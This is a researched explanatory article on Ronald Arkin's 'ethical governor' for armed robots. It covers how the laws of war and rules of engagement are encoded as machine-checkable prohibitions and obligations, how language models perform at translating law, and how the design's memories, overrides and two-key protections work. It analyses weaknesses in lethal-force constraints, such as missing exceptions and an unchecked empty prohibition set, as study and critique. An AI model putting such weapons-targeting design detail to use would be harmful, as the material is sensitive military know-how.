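# Encoding the laws of war and rules of engagement as permissions, obligations and prohibitions in a robot's memory

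## The laws of war, rules of engagement and the robot meant to follow them

Soldiers must follow both the laws of war and their rules of engagement. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, are the international rules on how armies may conduct hostilities. Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority on when, where, how and against whom its troops may use force. Since the mid-2000s, a few researchers have tried to write both into the software of armed robots, as permissions, obligations and prohibitions that a program can check before a weapon fires. The fullest attempt is the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed with colleagues between 2006 and 2009. The governor sits between a robot's controller and its weapons. It checks each lethal action the controller proposes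 against the stored rules, then allows, alters or blocks it. Arkin's group tested the governor only in simulation.

### Four legal principles

Lawyers disagree on how many principles underlie the laws of war. Reputable sources list between two and six, according to Just Security, a website on law and security. US military manuals had more or less settled on four before the Pentagon's 2015 manual started again from necessity, humanity and honour. The older four are more convenient here, with their ban on unnecessary suffering renamed "humanity".

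Military necessity justifies the measures "required to defeat the enemy as quickly and efficiently as possible", in the words of LSU Law's *Application of basic Law of Armed Combat (LOAC) principles*, so long as no other rule prohibits them. A commander therefore cannot plead necessity as an excuse for breaking a rule. Under this principle, an army may destroy property only when the war imperatively demands it. For example, engineers may blow up a bridge that carries enemy supplies, but they may not burn down a village in revenge as they leave it.

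The principle of humanity forbids causing suffering that serves no legitimate military purpose. The classic example is the ban on bullets that expand inside the body, since an ordinary bullet is enough to stop a soldier from fighting.

Discrimination, which lawyers more often call distinction, means telling combatants and military objectives from protected people and objects. It prohibits attacks on a civilian hospital that is serving as a hospital. The rule is harder to apply when a target's status is in doubt. In 2023 the US Department of Defense revised its law of war manual's guidance on the presumption that people and objects are civilian and on the steps attackers must take to verify a target. The revision also affirms that commanders may still act quickly on a good-faith assessment of the information they have. The law therefore does not require certainty, and any machine that applies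 it needs some substitute for good faith.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. For example, a commander must call off a strike on a lone supply truck if a full school bus stops beside it.

These rules differ considerably in what they require to apply. An armourer can ensure compliance with the ban on expanding bullets before anyone leaves the base. Sparing a hospital requires a person or machine that can recognise one. Proportionality requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and no treaty defines how much of one justifies the loss of the other.

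### Rules of engagement

The laws of war bind both sides in a conflict, while rules of engagement belong to one force and its chain of command. In the United States, rules of engagement come in two layers, one of which is the standing rules. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a reference work for US Army lawyers, describes these as a common template for everything from peacekeeping to war. They apply to all US military operations abroad, and at home to air and maritime defence. At their core, they set out when a unit may shoot back in self-defence, and at what. The standing rules are a commander's instrument. Lawyers help to write them, but the Secretary of Defense approves them and the operations staff maintains them.

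The second layer is mission rules of engagement. The Secretary may issue supplemental rules through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for one theatre, mission or operation, and these rules end or change with it.

Rules of engagement may narrow what the law allows but never widen it, and in practice they are often much narrower than the law. In *Rules of Engagement*, a primer for military lawyers, Phillips (1993) explained that both legal and non-legal factors restrict force. The legal factors are the right of self-defence, the laws of war and, for operations at home, domestic law. As an example of non-legal factors, the law lets a pilot attack enemy soldiers more or less wherever they are, but a mission order may confine the pilot to a marked box on the map because allied troops are on the far side of the line or because the government fears that a strike near a border would draw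 in another country.

At the bottom of the chain all of this has to fit on a card. US troops in Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 war against Iraq, carried one that allowed them to engage enemy military personnel and vehicles, subject to restrictions. Three of these, slightly shortened, were:

- Do not engage anyone who has surrendered or is out of battle through wounds.
- Avoid harming civilians unless necessary to save US lives.
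- Do not engage a hospital unless the enemy uses it against US forces, and then only after a warning, if the situation permits.

The second line replaces the legal text's weighing of harm against advantage, the test of proportionality, with a phrase about US lives. A soldier can supply the missing judgment from training and common sense, but a program has neither unless somebody provides them. Andrew Carswell, a former military lawyer who became the Red Cross's delegate to the US and Canadian forces, found that treaty and customary law are hard to turn into coherent rules of engagement even for human readers, and that soldiers and humanitarian workers make it harder by using different language for the same things.

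### Permitted, obligatory, forbidden

Logicians sort actions under a set of rules into three deontic categories, from a Greek word for what is binding.

An action is permitted if a person may do it. The 1991 card permitted a soldier to fire on an enemy supply truck but did not require it. An action is obligatory if leaving it undone breaks a rule. After a fight, for example, an army must search for the wounded and care for them, including the enemy's. An order to destroy every enemy convoy on a certain road can also make an attack obligatory. An action is forbidden if doing it breaks a rule, as when a soldier shoots a man who has put up his hands.

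A man who is not a lawful target now may have been one ten seconds earlier. Firing on a hospital is forbidden, but may become permitted after a warning if the enemy starts shooting from its windows. Whether an action is permitted, obligatory or forbidden therefore depends on its circumstances, and anyone who stores such rules in a computer must store the circumstances with them.

The laws of war contain many prohibitions and a good number of duties of care, but they hardly ever require anyone to shoot. A duty to shoot comes from orders, and Arkin's design follows the same division.

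### A robot with reflexes and a planner

Roboticists use "autonomy" in a limited sense. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, defines it as the ability to pick out and engage a target without further human intervention once people have assigned the task. He says the term doesn't imply free will or moral agency.

The machine he had in mind runs on a hybrid architecture, a common way to organise robot software. Its lower layer consists of reactive behaviours, each of which maps a stimulus directly to a response, such as turning the aircraft when an obstacle appears. These behaviours are fast because they involve no planning. Above them, a slower deliberative layer uses maps, goals and mission data to plan the route and decide which behaviours should be running. The robot needs both layers because planning alone would make it react too slowly, and reactive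 behaviours alone could not plan a route.

In an armed robot, "enemy vehicle in view, therefore fire" could be one of those reflexes. The ethical governor checks it a second time before any command reaches the actuators, the parts that move the machine and release its weapons. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within a safe speed. When the ethical governor blocks an action, it sends the reason up to the deliberative layer, which can look for another plan. Arkin's group treated the governor as an add-on that would also work on a robot with no planner.

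### The Army project

In an interview with Robohub, a robotics news site, Arkin traced his interest in the subject to the first international symposium on roboethics, in 2004. Two years later he submitted a proposal to the US Army Research Office and received a three-year grant of $300,000. It was "a hard sell", he told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, though he was surprised that nobody laughed at him when he raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting. The first year went to a survey of opinion on lethal robots, the second to the design of the system and the third to a working prototype.

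The project had a small staff for such a large subject. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), its final report to the Army, lists three half-time graduate students, one undergraduate and a tenth of Arkin's time. The report describes the technical aim as an artificial "conscience" that would limit a robot's actions according to the laws of war, the rules of engagement and other requirements.

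The theory appeared first, in a long 2007 technical report that proposed four components. The first, which became the governor, suppresses unlawful actions after the controller has proposed them. The second builds the constraints into the robot's behaviours so that it proposes fewer unlawful actions. The third changes the robot's later conduct after a violation through a simulated emotion such as guilt. The fourth advises operators of their responsibility before they send the robot out. In 2009 Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan demonstrated the governor on a simulated fixed-wing drone in MissionLab, the laboratory's own mission-planning software. Arkin's book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* collected the work in May of that year.

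The final report states that the project met all its goals, which were a design and a proof of concept. In his later essay, Arkin called the results "baby-steps" and denied that an army could field them.

### Why build it

Arkin's motive was humanitarian. He believes that a robot, though imperfect, could break the laws of war less often than soldiers do and so spare civilians. His 2010 article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons for this belief.

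The best of these reasons is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who waits to make sure that an approaching figure is unarmed may be killed, but a commander can accept losing a robot that way. This reason doesn't depend on future technology, though some of the others do. Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine reports from many sources faster. He adds that robots can operate without fear or anger, and that they could watch the human members of their own unit and report violations. They might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already expect. As an example, he cites the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

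Arkin bases the human side of his comparison on a survey for the US Army Surgeon General, in which behavioural health specialists questioned troops in Iraq in August and September 2006. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers* gives the count as 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. This was the fourth such survey of the war and the first to ask about battlefield ethics. About 10 percent of the troops reported that they had mistreated noncombatants. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Just under 10 percent of the troops said that their unit modified the rules of engagement to get the mission done. Despite having had ethics training, 28 percent of soldiers and 31 percent of marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do.

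The Army interpreted its own numbers more gently. The acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). That is fair for the answers on dignity and torture, which measured opinions, but not for the 10 percent, who were reporting their own conduct. However, "mistreatment" in the survey meant theft, needless damage to property, or hitting and kicking. None of the figures that Arkin takes from it counts unlawful killings, which a governor on an armed drone would have to prevent. The survey is decent evidence that soldiers under strain bend rules, but it gives no rate to compare with a robot's error rate, and no such error rate existed in 2010.

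Arkin's own article also contains evidence that human nature can restrain soldiers. He cites a US Army study of 400 men in the Second World War, which found that only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions, although 80 percent had the chance. Historians have since disputed the 15 percent figure. If it is even roughly right, some people survived because soldiers were reluctant to kill, and a robot would lack that reluctance unless its designers built it in.

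### Two assumptions

Arkin assumes, first, that weapons of this kind will come. He notes that some already exist, including the Patriot missile system, anti-tank mines and the Phalanx gun, which defends warships and can search, track and fire by itself. He suspects a ban would be about as ineffective as Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on the crossbow. But he qualifies his claim that lethal autonomy is inevitable with "perhaps unless outlawed by international law", and he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. His examples don't fully support his forecast, because a gun that shoots at missiles heading for a ship does not have to pick a fighter out of a crowd, and some weapons bans have held reasonably well, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. However, the quality of the governor's design does not depend on whether the forecast comes true.

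Much more depends on the second assumption, which is that the robot need only apply rules that people have already made, not work out right and wrong for itself. Arkin calls the aim "bounded morality", meaning correct conduct in narrow, well-defined situations, and he holds that this does not require the full moral faculties of a human being. A person always remains responsible for the weapon's use. The assumption spares engineers some very hard philosophical questions, but probably fewer than it seems to, because a rule like proportionality leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it. Arkin's list of "daunting problems remaining", published a year after the final report, opens with turning international protocols into representations that a machine can use, and also includes telling combatants from noncombatants.

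### The design in outline

Suppose a drone is to patrol a stretch of road. Long before the flight, people have turned the laws of war and the standing rules of engagement into constraints and stored them in long-term memory. Each constraint has a type, a condition that a machine can check and a description for human readers. For this patrol, staff load the mission's own rules, such as where the drone may attack and which kinds of target it must attack, into short-term memory. An operator authorises lethal force and accepts responsibility for it.

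The drone's sensors pick up three trucks, and its controller proposes to fire. The governor first gathers evidence on what the trucks are, how certain the identification is, where they are and what is near them. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the flight, the attack does not go ahead. Otherwise the governor checks the proposal against the prohibition set, which holds every active constraint that forbids lethal force, and blocks the attack if it violates any of them.

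If nothing forbids the attack, the governor checks the obligation set for a constraint that requires it. This step has no counterpart on a soldier's card. A soldier may fire if no rule forbids it, but the robot must also have an order that requires the shot.

The prototype then searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that destroys the target with acceptable harm to civilians. How much harm is acceptable depends on the target's priority from 1 to 5, which the prototype labels "military necessity", although the legal principle is much broader. If no combination passes, the drone does not fire. If one does, permission to fire, the true-or-false value on which the weapon depends, becomes true and the command goes to the actuators. The operator can override the governor, and nobody can alter the laws of war in long-term memory without a special two-key permission.

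## Turning legal text into constraints a machine can check

The governor can check only rules that someone has turned from sentences into data, and a mistake in that translation stays in the robot's memory until someone notices it. If a rule is translated badly, the governor could work as designed and still allow an unlawful attack.

### From a sentence to a record

One rule of engagement that Arkin's group used in its simulations forbids the drone from engaging enemy units outside the mission's boundaries. To encode it, a translator first finds the rule in the mission order and records its origin. The rule forbids lethal force, so its type is "prohibition".

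Next, the translator has to state when the rule applies, using only facts that the robot can establish. A module in the prototype turns data from sensors, maps and mission orders into true-or-false assertions, such as "target within kill zone" (an area where the mission allows attacks). For the boundary rule, the condition could be that this assertion is false. Finally, the translator adds a short and a full description for human readers.

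The finished record is a constraint. Arkin's group published one complete example, a rule on cultural property:

| Field | Purpose | Entry for cultural property |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Marks the rule as a prohibition of lethal force or an obligation to use it | Prohibition |
| Origin | Names the source for human readers | Laws of war |
| Active | Switches the rule on or off for the current mission | Active |
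| High-level description | Gives the operator a short label | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Sets out the law or order behind the rule | A ban on attacking cultural property, with examples |
| Classification | Sets the order in which the governor takes up the rules | Missing from the example |
| Logical form | States the condition | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

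The group wrote that the record has six fields, but its table lists seven. The field missing from the example, classification, takes one of five values: military necessity, proportionality, discrimination, double intention or "other". Classification affects only the order of checking, so the miscount is harmless.

The logical form uses propositional logic, which joins whole statements, each either true or false, with "and", "or" and "not". Arkin told Robohub that the logic in his group's work "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases".

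The governor's decision depends only on the logical form, and no part of the software compares that form with the descriptions. If the two differ, as they do in the group's own example, the operator may receive the wording of the law as the reason for a decision based on a different test.

### What happened to the cultural-property rule

The full description in the record closely follows Article 27 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, an early treaty on land warfare. That article requires armies to spare, as far as possible, buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity, as well as historic monuments. Under the logical form, the robot may not fire whenever it has identified its target with enough certainty and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

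The encoded rule forbids an attack on anything near a monument, which is broader than the law's ban on directing an attack at the monument itself. Enemy soldiers who gather beside a cathedral are still lawful targets, though the attacker has to take the likely damage to the cathedral into account. The governor would block an attack on them, and in one simulation it blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because they were in a cemetery. An ordinary cemetery might not count as cultural property under the 1954 Hague Convention, the main treaty on the subject, which covers property "of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people".

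An engineer also has to choose a distance for "near", because the treaties do not give one. The 1954 Convention grants special protection to some sites only if they lie an "adequate distance" from important military objectives, but it does not define that distance. At 50 metres the rule would affect few attacks, but at 500 metres it would forbid almost any attack in an old city centre.

The encoded rule also omits the law's exceptions. Article 27 protects buildings only if nobody is using them for military purposes at the time. The 1954 Convention lets an army waive the protection where military necessity "imperatively requires" it. If the enemy misuses a site under special protection, the attacker need not respect the site's immunity while the misuse lasts, but should first ask the enemy to stop if possible. A 1999 protocol to the Convention narrowed the waiver for the states that joined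 it. They may attack only if the property's function has made it a military objective and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, also takes misuse into account, but less directly. Its Article 53 bans acts of hostility against important monuments and places of worship and lists no exception, but it also bans using them to support the military effort. Under Article 85, an attack on a specially protected monument is a grave breach only if there is no evidence of such use and the monument is not right beside a military objective.

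Suppose an enemy crew fires mortars at a town from inside a monastery. The law may allow an attack on the crew, after a warning and with care for the building, but the encoded rule forbids it while the record is active.

On the whole, the encoded rule is stricter than the law, which is safer for a first prototype. But under this rule the people in the town remain under mortar fire, and an enemy who learns of the rule has a reason to move into monasteries.

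The rule also has two gaps in the other direction. First, it protects only landmarks that somebody has entered in the robot's data. The law protects a shrine whether or not it is on a map, and the 1954 Convention makes its blue-and-white emblem optional for most sites. Second, if the robot has not identified its target with enough certainty, "TargetDiscriminated" is false, so the whole condition is false and the prohibition does not apply. A separate test blocks the shot in that case, but anyone who copied the record into other software could lose that protection without noticing.

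### Simplifications that permit too much

The cultural-property rule turned out strict because its condition is broader than the one in the legal text and it omits the exceptions. A prohibition whose condition is too narrow would instead allow some acts that the law forbids.

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, for example, prohibits attacking a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unconscious or otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness and so cannot defend himself. The protection ends if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape. Someone encoding this rule in terms a camera can detect might write the condition "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetHandsRaised". That would protect a man with his hands up. But the condition is false for a man who waves a white shirt or lies unconscious beside his rifle, so this prohibition would not stop the robot from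 firing at him.

Restoring a missing exception can also make a rule too permissive. If a translator repaired the cultural-property rule by adding "AND NOT EnemyInsideLandmark", the robot could attack the monastery as soon as it detected one soldier inside. The rule would still omit the law's other requirements, such as that there is no alternative and that a warning is given where circumstances permit.

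The hardest case is probably the civilian who fights. Additional Protocol I protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance sets three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. No sensor measures any of these. If the translator substitutes "carries a weapon", the robot will treat a shepherd who keeps a rifle against thieves as a fighter, and will spare an unarmed man who is phoning in coordinates for the mortar crew. Because of the words "for such time as", the robot would also have to recognize when each person's participation starts and ends. Lawyers are still working out how the tests apply. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) examines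 the requirement of direct harm where civilians carry out cyber operations through AI.

### Ten kinds of rules of engagement

Rules of engagement vary even more than the laws of war in how easily they become conditions. Mark Martins, a US Army lawyer, sorted them into ten functional types in a 1994 article, *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*. Martins wrote for people who train soldiers, so the ranking by ease of encoding in this table is not his:

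| Type of rule | What it regulates | How readily it becomes a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial or geographic constraints | Where forces may fire or go | Easily: compare coordinates with a map |
| Approval to use weapons systems | Which commander must approve a weapon | Easily: look for a recorded approval |
| Arming orders | Who carries loaded weapons, and on whose order | Easily: a switch |
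| Restrictions on manpower | How many troops, and of which kinds, take part | Easily, but staff settle this before the mission |
| Eyes on target | Whether a person or sensor must observe the target | Fairly easily: require a current sensor track |
| Weapons control status and alert conditions | How to resolve doubt about a target, chiefly in air defence | Fairly easily: set a threshold for each status |
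| Restrictions on point targets and means of warfare | Which people, places and weapons are off limits | Easily for listed sites, with difficulty where the rule restates the laws of war |
| Protection of property and foreign nationals | What and whom force may defend, besides US troops and citizens | Partly: a list is easy, but recognising a threat is hard |
| Scale of force or challenge procedure | Which warnings and lesser measures come before deadly force | Partly: the sequence is easy, but judging the response is hard |
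| Hostility criteria | Which signs show that someone intends to attack | With difficulty |

In all the easy types, a person has already made the difficult decision. For example, a staff officer considers where friendly troops will be and which villages to avoid, then draws a boundary. The robot only has to compare a target's position with that boundary.

Hostility criteria leave the decision to the person at the scene. Martins described them as objective factors that help a soldier decide whether a possible attacker shows hostile intent. A program can check some of these factors, such as whether a car at a checkpoint has passed a marked line above a certain speed after two warnings. But a car might meet that condition because the driver is a bomber or because the brakes have failed. A soldier has the same problem, though he can also look at the driver's face, notice children in the back or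 remember that the same car came through yesterday.

Some more recent designs keep the vague term and use a language model to apply it. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten rules of engagement in plain English for a checkpoint mission. One of them forbids lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. The translator no longer has to define hostile intent, but whether the evidence confirms it now depends on the model's output, which nobody can read in advance as they could a stored condition.

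Another of the ten rules is more useful because it limits the system to defensive monitoring when intent is ambiguous. This default suits a robot, which can wait where a frightened soldier might shoot, but waiting endangers the people behind the checkpoint if the car contains a bomb.

### Abstract rules and judgement

The computer scientist Bruce McLaren studied the same problem in professional ethics, where he built a program that finds past cases relevant to an engineer's dilemma. His paper *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003) describes a gap between abstract, "open-textured" principles and concrete facts. He thought it difficult, if not impossible, to define a principle so that someone could apply it by deduction alone. Experts instead link principles to the facts of particular cases, and over time those links give the principles their meaning.

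Arkin drew on this work for a list of four difficulties with abstract rules, all of which arise in the laws of war:

- **Rules are highly abstract.** Additional Protocol I gives civilians "general protection against dangers arising from military operations", and the reader must work out what this means for a drone over a road.
- **Their conditions are imprecise and depend on context.** An attacker must do everything "feasible" to verify a target, and what is feasible for a drone with an hour of fuel may not be feasible for a patrol under fire.
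- **The required action may be vague too.** Armies must take "constant care" to spare civilians. A commander can know that the rule applies and still not know what to do next.
- **Rules conflict.** An order may require the destruction of a convoy that has stopped beside a hospital.

The governor's design largely avoids the last of these difficulties. All its prohibitions forbid lethal force, so a robot that holds fire satisfies every one of them. Where an obligation to fire conflicts with a prohibition, the prohibition takes precedence. The translator still has to deal with the other three difficulties before the governor can run.

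Critics of the whole approach mainly object that some legal terms cannot be reduced to a fixed test. Several states define "feasible" precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all circumstances ruling at the time, and no finite list of conditions can cover all circumstances. The US standing rules define hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force, but add that "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. Critics argue that soldiers follow such rules through a trained skill that people underestimate because they find it easy, and that a translator who replaces such a word with a fixed test has written a different rule. The same objection applies with more force to proportionality.

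Arkin replies that battlefield rules are more clear-cut than everyday or professional ethics. He concedes that this reduces the difficulties without removing them, which seems about right. Martins's list shows that many military rules are precise enough for a program, but much of that precision comes from decisions officers have already made for a particular mission. The general laws of war, which apply where nobody has decided in advance, are not obviously more precise than a code of medical ethics. A commander's duty to do everything "feasible" is about as open to interpretation as a doctor's duty to act in the patient's "best interests".

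His other reply is bounded morality, which means that commanders would send the robot only into situations its designers prepared for. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) similarly claims that engineers can make autonomous weapons "highly reliable in a narrow range of lawful behaviours". Bounded morality is the better reply because a drone that hunts tanks in an empty desert hardly ever has to apply the concept of direct participation in hostilities.

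However, bounded morality still requires somebody to predict that the situation will stay simple for the whole mission, and the robot needs a way to detect when it does not. Sensors can be wrong about a condition such as "no civilians within two kilometres", and the enemy has a reason to make it false, for example by driving the tanks into a town. The robot can hold fire if it detects the change, but otherwise it will keep applying the desert rules in the town.

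In one of the demonstrations by Arkin's group, the target was a convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi, rather than in an empty desert. Bounded morality can justify a system limited to simpler settings, but the narrower the system, the less it supports Arkin's larger hope that robots will behave better than soldiers in the confusing places where soldiers commit most of their violations.

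### Translation by language models

Encoding law by hand is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) reports anecdotal evidence from large projects that an experienced coder encodes only four or five pages a day. Language models could be much faster, and several groups have recently measured their accuracy on civilian law such as telecoms rules, building permits and data protection. Their results apply to the laws of war only by analogy.

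Horner and colleagues asked models to translate part of an Australian telecoms code into rules, each marked as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, and compared the output with rules written by experts. The models marked every rule correctly but did worse on the conditions. One of the best systems, a version of GPT-4o with extra training on the same code, produced 45 rules, of which 36 matched one of the experts' 52 rules in both condition and conclusion. Some of the unmatched rules were reasonable readings that the experts had left out. Others were errors, such as joining requirements with "and" where the law says "or". The models could therefore fill in the type field in Arkin's record, but not yet the logical form.

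Experts are not a very reliable standard, though. Horner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. When they worked independently, only about 3 percent of their rules agreed in meaning. After they settled on a shared list of terms, agreement rose to between 26 and 53 percent. Two careful lawyers would probably also produce different constraints from the same page of a law-of-war manual.

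A fixed vocabulary helps language models too. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had GPT-5.1 recreate 95 decision models behind a Dutch government website that tells people whether an activity needs a permit. When the prompt listed the inputs and outputs the official version used, the generated models were 37 to 54 percent more similar to it in structure. Even so, they gave the official answer in only 51 to 53 percent of test scenarios on average. For an armed robot, the list of inputs would be the assertions its sensors can support. It makes sense to settle that list before a person or a language model starts translating the law.

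Legal exceptions are hard to encode, and better models may not fix this. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models encode ten provisions of EU law, then used a program to find every combination of facts on which two encodings gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs that had enough in common to compare, about half differed on at least one combination. One disagreement concerned a system that infers people's race from their faces for the police. Four models treated it as prohibited and four did not, because they interpreted an exception for law enforcement in two ways. Legal commentators also disagree about this clause, so a stronger model might detect the ambiguity but could not settle what the law means.

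In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had language models encode the EU's data-protection law and check one another's work, and people then reviewed 120 of the results. The models did well where the law sets out explicit triggers. They did badly with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and violations by failing to act, where the encodings tended to permit too much, which is the most worrying result for a weapon. In one example, the law lets a health provider process workers' medical data, and the encoding extended that permission to the employer's personnel department.

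The laws of war often use the same structures. Hospitals have nearly absolute protection, with a narrow exception for misuse, and an attacker who fails to give a required warning breaks the law by omission. An encoding that permits attacks outside these limits could get patients killed.

None of these studies gives a reliable overall error rate. According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers have no standard way to evaluate such translations, so figures from different papers can't be compared. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, and they may well make fewer of the plain errors.

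For now, most proposals keep a person in the process. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that armed forces run their rules of engagement as executable clauses reviewed by a legal officer, though it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Review is sensible, but a lawyer reading a formula can easily miss what it omits. Vernie and Grabmair's method helps by turning each type of disagreement between encodings into a short story about concrete facts for a lawyer to judge. It cannot reveal a mistake that all the encodings share. But if someone compared the prototype's cultural-property rule with an encoding that included the treaty exceptions, the two would disagree about cases such as a mortar crew in a monastery, and the lawyer would soon see one.

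## Which rules go into long-term memory and which into short-term memory

A finished constraint goes into long-term memory if it applies to every mission, and into short-term memory if it comes from the current mission's orders. Where a constraint is stored determines how hard it is to change, how the operator learns about it and whether it can give the robot a reason to fire.

### The two databases

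| | Long-term memory | Short-term memory |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Laws of war and standing rules of engagement | Mission rules of engagement |
| Types of constraint | Prohibitions only | Prohibitions and obligations |
| How long an entry lasts | Over all missions, until someone changes it | Until the mission ends or its orders change |
| How the operator learns the rules | In training, with written acceptance of later changes | By reading and accepting each obligation before the mission |
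| Protection against changes | Two-key permission, at least for the laws of war | None described |

At least two people should be responsible for each constraint in either database. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, hold the person who writes a rule of engagement responsible for its content and a second person responsible for translating it into a form the machine can use. Before a robot in the field may use the constraint, its developer must also accept responsibility for its wording and ethics.

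When the controller proposes an attack, a part of the governor called the constraint marshaller retrieves every active constraint from both databases. It passes them to the constraint interpreter, which tests their conditions against the current evidence. A prohibition then has the same effect whichever database it came from, so a mission order not to fire near a certain village blocks an attack just as the Geneva Conventions do. Other components can query the databases by different criteria, so the operator's screen could, for example, list only the obligations.

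The terms "short-term memory" and "long-term memory" come from psychology and fit the robot only loosely. A person can hold a handful of items in short-term memory, usually for seconds, and some of them pass into long-term memory. The robot's short-term memory has no such limit, keeps an order for as long as the mission lasts, and transfers nothing to long-term memory. The part of the governor most like human short-term memory is its "evidence blackboard", which holds assertions such as "target within kill zone" that the software recomputes at every check. The terms suit the operator better, since the operator learns the lasting rules in training and reads the mission's rules shortly before take-off.

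### Where the standing rules belong

In the diagram of its design, Arkin's group places the laws of war and the standing rules of engagement in long-term memory, and only the mission rules in short-term memory. The division depends on how long a rule lasts. A standing rule that bars all fire across a certain border goes into long-term memory, while an order that bars Tuesday's patrol from firing east of a river goes into short-term memory. Summaries of the design often put the laws of war in long-term memory and the rules of engagement in short-term memory, without separating standing rules from mission rules. This is partly because one passage of the group's 2009 description comes close to that simpler division, although it does specify the rules "for a particular mission".

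Standing rules do change, though. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, the current US rules took effect in June 2005 and replaced editions from 1994 and 2000. A robot in service from 1994 to 2005 would have needed its long-term memory revised twice.

The same ban can also appear in both databases. According to the handbook, commanders may use rules of engagement to reinforce the law, for instance by repeating the ban on destroying religious or cultural property. A second copy gives some protection against a mistake in the first, since a single prohibition is enough to stop an attack. But it also makes the rule harder to correct. If lawyers add the missing exceptions to the cultural-property rule in long-term memory, an old copy in the mission orders will still block attacks that the law allows.

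### A memory that can only forbid

Long-term memory contains only prohibitions, so nothing in it can justify firing. Only an obligation can, and obligations exist only in the mission's orders, which are stored in short-term memory. Arkin and colleagues call these obligations "the sole justification for the use of lethal force". A robot with an empty short-term memory therefore cannot fire at anything, which is a sensible default while it is in a hangar or in transit.

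An empty long-term memory would be much more dangerous. The governor treats the prohibitions as satisfied when a proposed attack violates none of them, so an empty set would not block any attack. If long-term memory failed to load, an order to attack convoys would still be in force but the rule on hospitals would not. The published algorithm does not check whether the long-term rules are present. Engineers could add a check fairly easily, for example by grounding the robot unless its database matches an approved copy.

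The restriction to prohibitions also leaves out part of the law. Armies must collect the wounded, for example, but a constraint in this design can only forbid or require lethal force. The prototype's algorithm does include one related duty, which is to notify friendly forces to take a prisoner if a target has surrendered or is wounded. That instruction is part of the program itself and isn't stored in either memory.

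The standing rules fit long-term memory even less well. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff text, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Long-term memory can't hold the right, because a right is a permission and the constraint record has no type for permissions. The record has a type for obligations, but the design keeps those in short-term memory.

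Arkin argues that a robot does not need the right of self-defence because it need not protect itself. But unit self-defence also protects the soldiers around the robot, and Arkin and colleagues leave open the possibility that a robot might defend them. In this design, a commander would have to write that defence into the orders for every mission, although standing rules exist partly so that nobody has to remember to do this. If the commander forgot, a drone overhead would have no basis for firing on men ambushing the patrol below.

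Long-term memory is left with the limits that the standing rules place on self-defence. For example, US forces should warn an attacker and allow a chance to withdraw when time and circumstances permit. A translator could turn some of these limits into prohibitions. However, none of the constraints that Arkin's group printed from its 2009 demonstrations comes from the standing rules, so it is unclear what this part of the database would look like.

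### The active flag and the two keys

The active flag in each record lets staff keep a library of rules and switch on those that a mission needs. A rule about harbours, for example, could stay inactive while the robot operates in the mountains. The flag can also record an operator's override of a rule, which is much more serious, because switching off the rule on hospitals has the same effect as deleting it.

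The design requires two-key permission for any change to the laws of war in long-term memory. Arkin's group did not spell out the procedure, but the nearest model is their procedure for overrides, adapted from a US safety guideline for unmanned systems. It requires two separate messages, in the right order, from two different authorised sources, neither of which may be the platform that launches the robot. Applied to the laws of war, this would prevent a single malicious officer or typing error from changing the rules.

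Two people can still agree on something unlawful. In an interview with the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsible innovation, Arkin accepted that people might switch the limits off, and compared this to a commander ordering troops to do something unethical. The comparison is only partly fair, because troops sometimes refuse such orders, while a database accepts any change entered with the right codes.

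The two-key requirement refers to the laws of war and may not cover the standing rules in the same database. The design also doesn't state whether changing a flag before a mission counts as a change to long-term memory. It should count, because otherwise one person could disable the rule on hospitals without changing its text.

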